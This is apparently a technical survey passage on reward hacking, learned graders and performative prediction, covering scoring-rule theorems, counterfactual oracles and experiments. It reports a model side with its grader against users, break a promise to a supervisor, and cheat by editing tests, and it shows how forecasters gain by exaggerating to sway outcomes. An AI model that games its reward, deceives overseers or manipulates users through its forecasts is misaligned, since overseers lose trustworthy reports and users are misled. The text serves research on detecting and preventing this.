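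Still, the policy did not visibly cheat. It made as many factual claims per answer as before, so it had not become vague, and Gemini graded a growing share of its corrections as successful as training went on. One likely reason is that the reward probes were run on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text, so the policy could raise its reward only by writing different text. The reward also multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, which lowered the reward for gibberish. Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues think it plausible that with more optimization the policy would learn to evade the probes. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so a policy that exploited Gemini's errors would look successful.

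### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a partial answer to how far a policy can safely move from the replies on which the predictor was accurate. It calls a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over what a base policy does, where the base policy might be the assistant before reinforcement learning. It defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is narrower than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which nearly every proxy is hackable. It also fits learned predictors well, because a predictor that is accurate on the base policy's outputs will normally be a correlated proxy.

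In one example, self-driving cars in a traffic simulator earn reward for the average speed of all vehicles. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Cars optimized for this reward block the on-ramps, so highway traffic speeds up while the drivers behind them wait indefinitely.

For a policy that writes a single reply, let Δp and Δq be the changes in mean p and mean q from the base policy to the new one, and let σₚ and σ_q be the standard deviations of p and q over the base policy's replies. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

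Δq/σ_q ≥ (1/r) × [Δp/σₚ − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The term χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. Each reply has a ratio, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The value of χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's replies, minus 1.

In the router example, the correlation r is 0.985. If the assistant switches to careful diagnosis every time, χ² is 2.3, and the bound guarantees that q rises by at least 0.18 on average. The actual rise is 0.21. If the assistant always makes the false claim, which the base policy made once in a thousand replies, χ² is 999, and the bound allows q to fall by as much as 0.29. The actual fall is almost exactly that large. So even with a correlation of 0.985, q can fall sharply when the policy concentrates on something the base policy rarely did.

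The bound requires the base policy to give some probability to everything the new policy does. Language models give almost any text some probability, but often so little that χ² becomes enormous and the guarantee is useless. The designer also needs r, which depends on the true reward, and an ordinary sample is likely to miss the errors that matter most after optimization. For example, a sample of 500 ordinary router replies has a 61% chance of containing no false claim. If it contains none, a designer who measured q perfectly on it would set r to 1, which removes the penalty for moving away from the base policy.

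The result suggests maximizing the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Developers more often penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base policy, which grows much more slowly for rare behaviour. For the two router policies, the KL divergence is 1.2 and 6.9, while χ² is 2.3 and 999. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. Without a penalty, the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2. It rose to 16.8 with the KL penalty and 16.9 with the χ² penalty, but the difference between the two penalties was well within the variation between runs.

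The choice of what to compare mattered more in long tasks. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy could stay close to the base policy in every decision and still drive patients' glucose far outside the healthy range, because small changes added up. Penalties on the states and actions that the policy reached improved on the base policy, but penalties on individual decisions did not.

### Learning to serve the grader

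A penalty of this kind limits how far the policy moves, but not what it learns during training. A policy that tries to solve the user's problem and one that tries to satisfy the grader can earn different rewards only when p and q disagree.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such conflicts by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the automated grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another; the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party liked but not how any AI system behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is seeking reward to that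 extent.

They applied this method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the late checkpoints were more inclined than the early ones to side with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The model's choices in conflicts between other parties changed little.

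The same thing happened in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When they said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the gap arose mainly because it kept its promise when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty.

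In the verifier experiments, the policy that learned to write an opening brace was exploiting a flaw in one verifier, and the exploit would stop working with a new one. A policy that acts on its beliefs about the grader can adapt once it learns what the new verifier rewards. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the increase was weak or uncertain on two of the four main evaluations. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. But Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, which another group had trained on coding tasks until it cheated by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the one that cheated.

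### When no outcome ever arrives

Some questions have no outcome that a trainer could wait for, or have an outcome that is impractical to check. Trainers can compare reports on these questions with each other. Majority voting does this, but it rewards agreement even on a wrong answer. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys, rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted.

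Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used it against sycophancy, the tendency of language models to repeat a user's stated opinion. For each true-or-false question, the model writes 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction p of the share of responses that will answer "true". If a fraction f of the responses give some answer, and g is the geometric mean of the shares predicted for that answer, each response with that answer receives ln(f/g). Each response also receives a prediction score, which is the logarithmic rule applied to p with the group's answers as the outcomes, shifted so that a perfect prediction scores 0.

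Suppose a user insists that a false statement is true, 70% of the responses agree, and every response predicts that 80% will agree. Answering "true" then earns ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13, while answering "false" earns ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41. The prediction score is −0.03 for every response, so "false" still scores higher overall. Majority voting would have chosen the sycophantic answer, "true".

The predictions determine this result. If every response had predicted 50%, "true" would have earned 0.34 and "false" −0.51. The proof that the score rewards honesty therefore needs strong assumptions about the other respondents. Each must draw its private opinion independently from the same distribution, and all must share prior beliefs about that distribution. Different opinions must also lead to different expectations about the group. Someone who holds an opinion then expects it to be more common than others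 do, so the group as a whole tends to underestimate how common it is.

The basic theorem assumes that all the other respondents answer and predict honestly. A second version allows each of them to repeat the user's view with some fixed probability, as long as this happens independently of its private opinion and its predictions correctly account for the group's sycophancy. A model has no direct way to know that probability. Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to calibrate the predictions first, and acknowledge that the reward can favour sycophancy until then. Their proof that honesty has an advantage covers only sufficiently large groups, and it does not guarantee that 64 respondents are enough.

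In their main experiment, the share of answers that SmolLM3-3B, a small model, changed under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. When they dropped the prediction score, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything. Three of the four other models they tried showed no significant reduction on the same questions. Some results also fit the theory poorly. The prediction score alone reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward, although it depends on a response's own answer only through the group average. A variant with a stronger guarantee for small groups had no significant benefit. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers did slightly better than the full reward with about one eightieth of the compute, so the method makes most sense where correct answers are unavailable.

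Even if all the assumptions hold, an honest response reports what the model believes, which may be false. All 64 responses come from the same model and share its misconceptions. If they all repeat a myth and confidently predict that they will, every response gets zero reward, so training doesn't push the model to change its answer.

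## Predictions that change what they predict

The outcome for the router arrives within a week, so the company can score its predictor against it. Under a strictly proper rule, the accurate forecast has the highest expected score, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the router. But if the company shows each forecast to the user, the forecast can affect the outcome that determines its score. Someone who reads that the fix will probably work may follow every step carefully, while someone who reads that it probably won't may give up after the first.

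A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues brought the term into machine learning in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a person who says "I apologize" is making an apology, not describing one. One of the paper's examples is a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road stops being the fastest.

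### Several accurate answers

Write f(p) for the probability of the event once the forecaster has reported p, so that q = f(p). If nobody reacts to the forecast, f is flat. A report is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means that it is still accurate after we count its own influence. A report is performatively optimal if no other report has a higher expected score when we score each one against the probability it brings about:

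f(p) S(p, 1) + (1 − f(p)) S(p, 0).

When f is flat, meaning the report doesn't affect the outcome's probability, the optimal report under a strictly proper scoring rule equals the fixed point. Otherwise the two can differ, and there may be several fixed points or none.

If f has no jumps, there is at least one fixed point, because its curve must meet the diagonal somewhere between p = 0 and p = 1. There is exactly one if changing the report always changes the probability by a smaller amount. If f has jumps, there may be none. Boeken and colleagues describe a stylized epidemic in which policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. Many infections then occur only when the forecast is one half or lower, so no forecast is accurate.

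For the newspaper whose AI predicts a bank run, Oesterheld and colleagues use the formula

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three are fixed points. Under the Brier score, these three reports and two others have the following results.

| Reported chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.090 |
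| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

Suppose a newspaper prints the probability of a bank run, and its forecast affects whether the run happens. A forecast of 0.1 and a forecast of 0.9 could each be right once printed, but printing 0.9 would probably start a run. Under the Brier score, these two forecasts are equally good, and both are much better than 0.6.

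No strictly proper rule can make 0.6 the best of the three fixed points. An honest report of q earns G(q), the height of the honest-score curve at q. Because G is strictly convex and 0.6 lies between 0.1 and 0.9, G(0.6) is below a weighted average of G(0.1) and G(0.9), so at least one of those is higher than G(0.6). An earlier blog post on the same work, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, proves that for any fixed point, either all the higher ones or all the lower ones earn more. If the rule treats the two outcomes symmetrically, the fixed point farther from 0.5 earns more.

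An asymmetric rule can favour one outcome. If the newspaper adds a bonus of 1 to the Brier score whenever the bank survives, the honest-score curve becomes (1 − q)², and the fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 score 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01.

The best report is not a fixed point in either version. Under the plain Brier score, the AI's best report is a 100% chance of a run, although the actual chance is then 94.6%. With the bonus, its best report is about 2%, when the actual chance is 8%.

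Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a reader can rely on an accurate number when making a decision. This standard does not measure whether the outcome is good. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a hospital model that predicts a patient's death. Doctors who believe it may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the forecast. A readmission model can instead undermine its own forecast, when a high predicted risk leads the hospital to arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient from coming back.

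### The profit in an exaggerated forecast

A single fixed point does not ensure an honest report either. Suppose that for a routine router fault, the chance of a fix depends on the forecast shown to the user as follows:

f(p) = 0.8 + 0.2(p − 0.8).

Raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the chance of success by two. The only accurate report is 0.8.

| Report p | Actual probability f(p) | Honest score G | Misreporting penalty | Expected Brier score |
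|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.78 | −0.1716 | 0.0064 | −0.1780 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.1600 | 0 | −0.1600 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.1476 | 0.0064 | −0.1540 |
| 1.00 | 0.84 | −0.1344 | 0.0256 | −0.1600 |

Reporting 0.9 earns the highest score, although it is eight percentage points too high. Reporting complete certainty earns the same score as reporting honestly.

The gain comes from the slope of G, which for the Brier score is 0.6 at 0.8. If the predictor raises its report from 0.8 to 0.8 + d, the actual probability rises by 0.2d and the honest score rises by about 0.12d. The report is then off by 0.8d, and the misreporting penalty is the square of that error, 0.64d². For small d, the penalty is much smaller than the gain, so a slight exaggeration raises the expected score. The curvature of G adds another 0.04d², making the net gain 0.12d − 0.6d², which peaks at 0.006 when d = 0.1.

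*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains the incentive with a betting market. A forecaster who reports 0.8 earns 0.6 more if the fix works than if it fails, as if she held 0.6 of a share that pays 1 on success. Moving her report to 0.9 is like buying another 0.2 of a share as the price rises from 0.8 to 0.9. She pays an average of 0.85 per share for something worth 0.82, so she loses 0.006 on the purchase. But the purchase also raises the value of a share by 0.02, which adds 0.012 to the value of the 0.6 of a share she already held. She comes out 0.006 ahead, as the predictor does.

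In difficult cases, the same reasoning favors a discouraging forecast. If the only accurate report is 0.2 and the forecast has the same influence, the highest-scoring report is 0.1, which discourages the user and lowers the chance of a fix from 0.2 to 0.18. A fixed point of 0.5 is an exception because the Brier curve is level there. Honesty then remains optimal as long as the slope of f is below one half. Above that, reporting complete certainty scores best. At a slope of 0.8, a report of 1 raises the actual probability to 0.9 and scores −0.10, while the honest report scores −0.25.

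### No strictly proper rule is immune

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem can arise under every strictly proper rule. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is an f whose only fixed point is that probability but under which some other report scores higher.

The proof starts with the extreme case f(p) = p, where the actual probability always equals the report. The predictor's score is then G(p), and since G is strictly convex, some report p′ scores higher than the chosen fixed point p*. The next step is to reduce the influence slightly, so that for any report other than p*, the actual probability is a little closer to p* than the report is. This makes p* the only fixed point, and therefore the only honest report. If the reduction is small enough, the score for p′ hardly changes and is still higher than the score for p*.

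A second theorem shows that such cases are the norm. At a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, the misreporting penalty has zero slope, so the report can be optimal only if changing it has no first-order effect on the honest score. With two outcomes, this requires f or G to have zero slope at that point, which would be a coincidence. If f is drawn at random from a smooth family that gives such coincidences zero probability, then with probability 1 no optimal report between 0 and 1 is a fixed point.

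Boeken and colleagues reach a related result for conditional forecasts, which state a probability for each way that people might respond. An accurate conditional forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, but a scoring rule can still reward an inaccurate one. For example, honest forecasts might lead people to a response under which an event has probability 0.5, where the honest report of 0.5 earns −0.25 under the Brier score. If an inaccurate forecast instead leads them to a response under which the probability is 0.9, a report of 0.8 earns −0.10 on average, so the inaccurate forecast scores higher. Their theorem covers any rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easily predicted event can earn more than a correct forecast of a less predictable one.

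### How large the error can be

The error in an optimal report depends on three quantities. For two outcomes, the bound from Oesterheld and colleagues is

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

The first factor, f′(p), is how much a small change in the report changes the event's probability. The second, G′(p), is the difference between the scores for the two outcomes, which is the forecaster's stake in the event. The third, G″(p), is how sharply G curves, which determines the penalty for a small misreport. The error can be large when the influence and the stake are large and the penalty is small.

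For the router forecast of 0.9, the influence is 0.2, the stake is 0.8 and the bend is 2, so the bound is 0.2 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.08, which equals the actual error. With two outcomes, the bound is exact for any optimal report strictly between 0 and 1. If the influence is always below 1, a related bound limits the distance between the optimal report and the fixed point. It is the error bound divided by 1 minus the greatest influence. For the router, this is 0.08/0.8 = 0.1, which equals the actual distance. This bound grows without limit as the greatest influence approaches 1.

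Under the Brier score, the error is at most half the influence. Under the logarithmic rule, it is at most about 0.22 times the influence, because the penalty gets steeper as a forecast approaches 0 or 1. In the router case, the best report under the logarithmic rule is about 0.855, and the actual probability given that report is 0.811.

An error of less than one percentage point may still matter a great deal when the event is rare. Suppose the accurate chance of success is 0.99, again with an influence of 0.2. Under the Brier score, the predictor does best by reporting that the fix is certain to work, although it will fail 0.8% of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, it does best by reporting a failure risk of about 0.4%, which is about half the actual risk of 0.9%.

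### Making the error smaller

For two outcomes, a designer who knows an upper limit on the influence can make the error as small as desired by choosing a G whose bend is large compared with its slope everywhere. If the slope is e^(Kp), the bend is K times the slope, and the error is at most the influence divided by K. If the influence is at most 0.2, K = 20 keeps the error to at most 0.01.

But the stakes then vary enormously from one probability to another. With K = 20, the penalty for the same small misreport is about 22,000 times as large when the actual probability is 0.75 as when it is 0.25. If the influence can be as high as 1, the same accuracy requires K = 100, and the ratio exceeds 10²¹. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that guarantees small errors has stakes that vary exponentially, even if we leave out probabilities near 0 and 1. They point out that an AI trained with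 such a rule might learn to predict much better near 2/3 than near 1/2. A human forecaster would have millions of dollars at stake in some forecasts and a few cents in others.

The choice among fixed points is also open to manipulation, even when reports are nearly honest. The exponential curve rises all the way from 0 to 1, so it gives higher scores to fixed points at which the event is more likely. In the bank example, with a large enough K, the best report would be close to 0.9, and the newspaper would probably start a run. Mirroring the curve would lead to a report near 0.1.

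Even this solution fails when there are three or more outcomes. Forecasts of two outcomes lie along a line, so the stakes can grow steadily from one end to the other. Forecasts of three outcomes, such as whether a bank will survive, be rescued or fail, fill a triangle. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the designer knows only the maximum influence, some error remains possible under every proper rule. When the influence is weak, a rule such as Brier guarantees a small error, but the unavoidable error under any proper rule is at least proportional to the influence.

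### Simulated forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated optimal reports in simple simulations with two outcomes. They used straight-line functions f, varying the slope from 0 to 1 and the location of the fixed point. For slopes up to 0.5, the worst errors matched the theoretical bounds. Under the Brier score, the worst error was 5 percentage points at a slope of 0.1 and 25 points at 0.5. At higher slopes, the worst error shrank because reports cannot go beyond 0 or 1 and f gets closer to the diagonal, where every report is accurate.

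With five outcomes, they drew five random probability distributions and made the actual distribution a mixture of these, weighted by the reported probabilities. They generated 1,000 such cases and got results for 948, having stopped any that ran longer than two minutes. Under the quadratic score, the average distance between the optimal report and the actual distribution was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Half of these distances were between 0.04 and 0.14. The optimal report was farther from the fixed point, at an average distance of 0.15.

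The general bound was far too high here, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average. A version that also uses the report exceeded it by only 0.06, but nobody can calculate that version until the report arrives. The error correlated somewhat more strongly with the location of the fixed point (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31). Forecasts tended to be less accurate when the fixed point strongly favoured some outcomes over others, as one would expect if the forecaster's stake matters.

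These figures show what an optimizer would do in a simulated world. Influence in the five-outcome cases averaged about 0.56, so the reports often had considerable power over the outcome. The simulations don't measure how much influence real forecasts have.

### When users or the assistant see the forecast

The company's predictor could influence outcomes through the user, as above, or through the assistant. For instance, the assistant might read the forecast before replying and take more care when the forecast is low. A lower forecast would then raise the chance of success, so f would slope downward. The table shows the best report under the Brier score for an easy and a hard fault, with an influence of 0.2 in either direction.

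| Effect of a higher forecast | Accurate report | Best report | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user, easy fault | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Encourages the user, hard fault | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Assistant takes less trouble, easy fault | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Assistant takes less trouble, hard fault | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

In every case, the best report moves the actual probability away from one half. The last row is the most troubling because a slightly over-optimistic forecast about a hard fault leads the assistant to spend less effort on a customer who needs it, which makes failure easier to predict. In the third row, the customer benefits from a forecast that is too low. Because the error varies in direction, the company could not correct it by subtracting a few points from every forecast.

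A bonus of 1 for each router fixed would remove the reason to discourage users, but it would make the forecasts too optimistic. For the hard fault, the best report to show the user would be 0.27, while the actual probability would be 0.21. For the easy fault, the best report would be 1 and the actual probability 0.84, so the error would double from 8 to 16 points. The predictor would gain more from each success, so it would have a stronger reason to exaggerate.

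These examples involve one forecast at a time. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* notes that an AI may have little influence on the world through a single yes-or-no prediction, but that this influence could build up over many. The post also warns that a unique and safe fixed point would not be enough for safety, since the predictor may score higher by reporting something else.

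A predictor can also be wrong without any incentive to manipulate. Suppose the company trained it on conversations from before users saw forecasts, when 75% of routine faults got fixed. It would report 0.75, and the encouragement would raise the actual probability to 0.79. Retraining on the new results would improve its accuracy, but Fybish and Susnjak describe how a readmission model retrained on patients who received preventive care may underestimate the risk to patients who don't. Similarly, if the assistant's extra effort got more hard faults fixed, a retrained predictor could overestimate the chance of fixing them without that effort.

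### What a real predictor would have to learn

The theorems describe a forecaster that knows f and chooses the report with the highest score. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the expert knows f and the principal does not. Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that developers normally don't know how the world will respond to a model and can only observe the response after they deploy it. Fybish and Susnjak call the unknown response one of the main obstacles to finding performatively optimal models.

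Even plentiful past data may not reveal the forecast's influence. If the predictor has always reported 0.8 for routine faults, and 80% of them got fixed, the records look the same whether the forecast had an influence of 0.2 or none. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as a lack of coverage: data from a single deployed model doesn't show what other predictions would have caused. A language model might still be able to estimate f roughly, since ordinary text contains much about how people respond to encouragement.

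The training method also has to count the influence. Ordinary supervised training takes the recorded outcomes as given and moves each report towards them. At a report of 0.8 in the router example, it applies no pressure in either direction. The full gradient of the expected score, which is the direction and rate of its steepest increase, has a second term for the report's effect on the outcome:

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p) G′(p).

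At a report of 0.8, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.12, so the full gradient pushes the report up. At 0.9, the terms are −0.16 and 0.16, so they cancel. Supervised training follows only the first term. Reinforcement learning can follow both without a formula for f, by trying different reports on real users.

Even then, a small advantage may be hard to detect. Reporting 0.9 earns only 0.006 more on average than reporting 0.8, and individual scores vary by far more than that. The company would need about 17,000 forecasts of each kind for the difference to equal two standard errors. When the fixed point is 0.5 and the influence is 0.8, a forecast of 0 or 1 earns 0.15 more on average than an honest one, and about 16 forecasts of each kind would be enough. Training is therefore much more likely to lead to manipulation when the forecast strongly influences the outcome.

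Research on performative prediction often aims for the optimum, the model with the lowest loss after the world has responded to it. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that people who deploy a model usually want this, and they regard performative stability, in which retraining on the resulting data leaves the model unchanged, mainly as an easier substitute. That makes sense for a bank that wants fewer errors in its lending decisions. But the same objective rewards a forecaster for making events more predictable, which Oesterheld and colleagues want to avoid. Kehrenberg and colleagues themselves advise against building voters' reactions into an election forecast, which they think should be simple enough to audit and free of attempts to manipulate voters.

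The field also has little evidence about how predictions influence real outcomes. Most experiments take an existing dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how the world responded to a series of different deployed models. They say that collecting one could be slow, expensive or unethical, and that standard benchmarks are scarce. The support company could measure its own f by adding small random changes to the forecasts it shows and comparing how many routers get fixed, but it would have to show some customers numbers it believes are wrong.

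## Removing the predictor's influence from its own score

A predictor that can influence the outcome gains by exaggerating, because changing its report also changes the outcome that determines its score. A designer can keep a strictly proper rule and ensure that this influence doesn't raise the predictor's score. Several methods attempt this, and they don't all lead to the same forecast.

### Holding the outcome still

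Ordinary retraining already works this way. Suppose the company shows users a forecast p for a routine fault, records how many routers recover, and fits its next forecast to those records. Under a strictly proper rule, the best fit to outcomes that occur with probability f(p) is f(p). With the earlier response, f(p) = 0.8 + 0.2(p − 0.8), a predictor that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.82, then 0.804, then 0.801. It moves away from 0.9, the report with the highest expected score, because each round compares possible forecasts against outcomes that have already happened.

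In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a model performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data produced by using the first. In one of their examples, the probability that a coin lands heads depends on the forecast. If that probability is 1/2 + μ when the forecast is one half, and the forecast has influence ε, then the stable forecast is 1/2 + μ/(1 − ε) and the forecast with the best expected score is 1/2 + μ/(1 − 2ε). The router is the same problem with μ = 0.24 and ε = 0.2, so its stable forecast is 0.8 and its best-scoring forecast is 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, a single forecast is performatively stable if and only if it is a fixed point.

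Ordinary supervised training treats each recorded outcome as a constant and ignores how the outcome depended on the report, which programmers call a stop-gradient. As a result, it approaches a fixed point in smaller steps.

In the bank example, f has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated retraining from two different starting forecasts goes as follows.

| Rounds of retraining | Start at 0.50 | Start at 0.70 |
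|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Limit | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by the slope of f there. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so nearby forecasts converge on those points. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so nearby forecasts move away. Which of the two points the forecast reaches depends only on whether it started above or below 0.6.

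The scores don't affect this choice. If the newspaper added its bonus for the bank's survival, the table would not change, because the bonus doesn't depend on p and cancels when the trainer compares reports. So the AI has no incentive to start a run, but the newspaper also can't use a bonus to steer it away from one. Treutlein and Hudson argue in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that an arbitrary choice is safer than one optimized for a goal that doesn't match ours. They still think the safest predictors would forecast only what they cannot influence.

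Retraining may also never reach a stable model. In the epidemic example, many infections occur if and only if the forecast is one half or lower. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, describe a problem like this where retraining on the latest data makes the forecasts alternate forever between 0 and 1. Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be computationally intractable if forecasts strongly influence outcomes. They propose keeping all the models produced during training and using one at random. They prove that this mixture becomes stable, however outcomes respond to the forecasts, if the training method has "no regret", meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight.

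In the epidemic example, fitting each forecast to all past outcomes instead of only the latest has this property, and the forecasts settle near one half. An outbreak follows every forecast of exactly one half, but none follows a forecast slightly above it. The forecasts are right on average even though each one is badly wrong about its own outcome.

A stable model may also perform poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the highest loss of any model. Likewise, in the earlier forecasting case with a fixed point of 0.5 and an influence of 0.8, the honest report has the worst expected Brier score. Ranking last would be a serious failure for a bank that wants fewer lending errors. It matters less for a forecaster, because the other reports score better only by making the outcome more predictable.

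For trained AI systems, the more pressing objection is that many training methods don't treat the outcome as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that common forms of reinforcement learning would optimize the full score, including the report's effect on the outcome. A search over training settings that keeps the version with the highest total score would do the same, even if each version used a stop-gradient internally.

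They suggest that a technique called decoupled approval could help when the trainer can't differentiate the score. In the router case, the company could draw two forecasts from the predictor, show the user one, and use the outcome to score the other. The user never saw the scored forecast, so its reward could not have come from influencing them.

### Scoring only what nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a related method for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. On a small random share of questions, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. On all other questions, the oracle receives zero reward and its episode ends before anyone reads the answer. Only unread answers can receive a nonzero reward, and they can't affect the outcome, so the classical guarantee applies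 again, and the oracle's best report is the probability of the event if nobody reads the answer.

That probability may be wrong for the forecasts that people do read, because reading them can change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. An accurate published forecast would have been 10.5.

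For warnings, people may want a forecast of what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes the answer will prevent them.

The company can't use the forecasts it hides, but hiding fewer of them slows learning. If it hides 1%, the predictor needs a million forecasts to get 10,000 scored outcomes. The zero rewards also shrink the average advantage of a more accurate report. When q = 0.75, a report of 0.75 beats one of 0.65 by 0.01 on hidden forecasts, but by only 0.0001 on average once the zeros are included. Zero is also the best possible Brier score, so a learner that treated the zeros as real scores would count at least 99% of its forecasts as perfect. A commenter in the discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* suggests skipping the update whenever people read the answer, which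 removes the misleading zeros but still leaves few outcomes to learn from.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version that hides answers only inside the system's planning model, so people can use every real forecast. The forecasts then depend on how well that model represents a world without readers, and the company no longer collects hidden forecasts to test the model.

The guarantee also depends on what people do after an answer is hidden from them. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer depends on the second one's influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, doubt that operators would comply, because operators want all their questions answered and could easily rephrase one. Answers to related questions could also reveal the hidden answer.

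Oracles at different companies create the same problem unless the companies hide answers to the same questions at the same time. Suppose that when one company hides its forecast of a bank run, people still read the other's. If the other forecast is p, the first oracle's best report is f(p), and the same holds in reverse. The oracles' responses to each other then work like retraining a single predictor, and both can end up at 0.1 or both at 0.9. Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding this would require forecasts of a world in which nobody can build an oracle, and they don't know how to train an oracle to make them.

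### Forecasts that depend on the response

The company could also keep showing its forecasts but predict something that they don't affect. Suppose a higher forecast helps only by persuading more users to complete every step. Users who complete every step have a 0.9 chance of success, and the others have a 0.4 chance. The company can show both numbers, and they remain accurate whether 50% or 90% of users complete every step.

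This approach also works for the epidemic, where no single forecast was accurate. The accurate conditional forecast is that many infections are certain without social distancing and impossible with it. Boeken and colleagues prove that an accurate conditional forecast exists in every model that fits a given causal diagram if and only if the condition blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. When it does, the target no longer depends on the forecast. If every response also remains possible under every forecast, a single round of fitting on unlimited data finds the accurate numbers, and retraining leaves them unchanged.

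It is hard to find a condition that blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. If an encouraging forecast also makes users try again the next day, completing the steps doesn't capture all of its influence. A hidden common cause of completion and success, such as the difficulty of the fault, can open another path. If a discouraging forecast makes everyone give up except users with easy faults, the success rate among those who finish will be higher than usual, although the steps work no better than before. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be hard to justify in practice, and their theory covers only conditions that take discrete values.

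Even with a suitable condition, classical scoring rules can reward dishonest forecasts. Users who complete the steps are more predictable than those who don't, so an honest forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.09 for those who complete them and −0.24 for the others. If 80% complete them, the expected score overall is −0.12. Suppose that stating the chance for the others as 0.3 instead of the true 0.4 would scare more users into finishing and raise the share to 90%. The forecaster would then expect −0.106, which is higher than the honest score. The impossibility theorem of Boeken and colleagues shows that this problem is general and remains even if every response always has some chance of occurring.

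### Paying only for accuracy

In this example, the lie pays because it raises the honest score G(q) by more than the misreporting penalty. Boeken and colleagues therefore propose scoring the forecaster by the penalty alone. The penalty depends on the unknown q, so they estimate it from several outcomes under the same condition. For the Brier score, if a share ȳ of n outcomes are successes, the estimate is

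(ȳ − p)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1).

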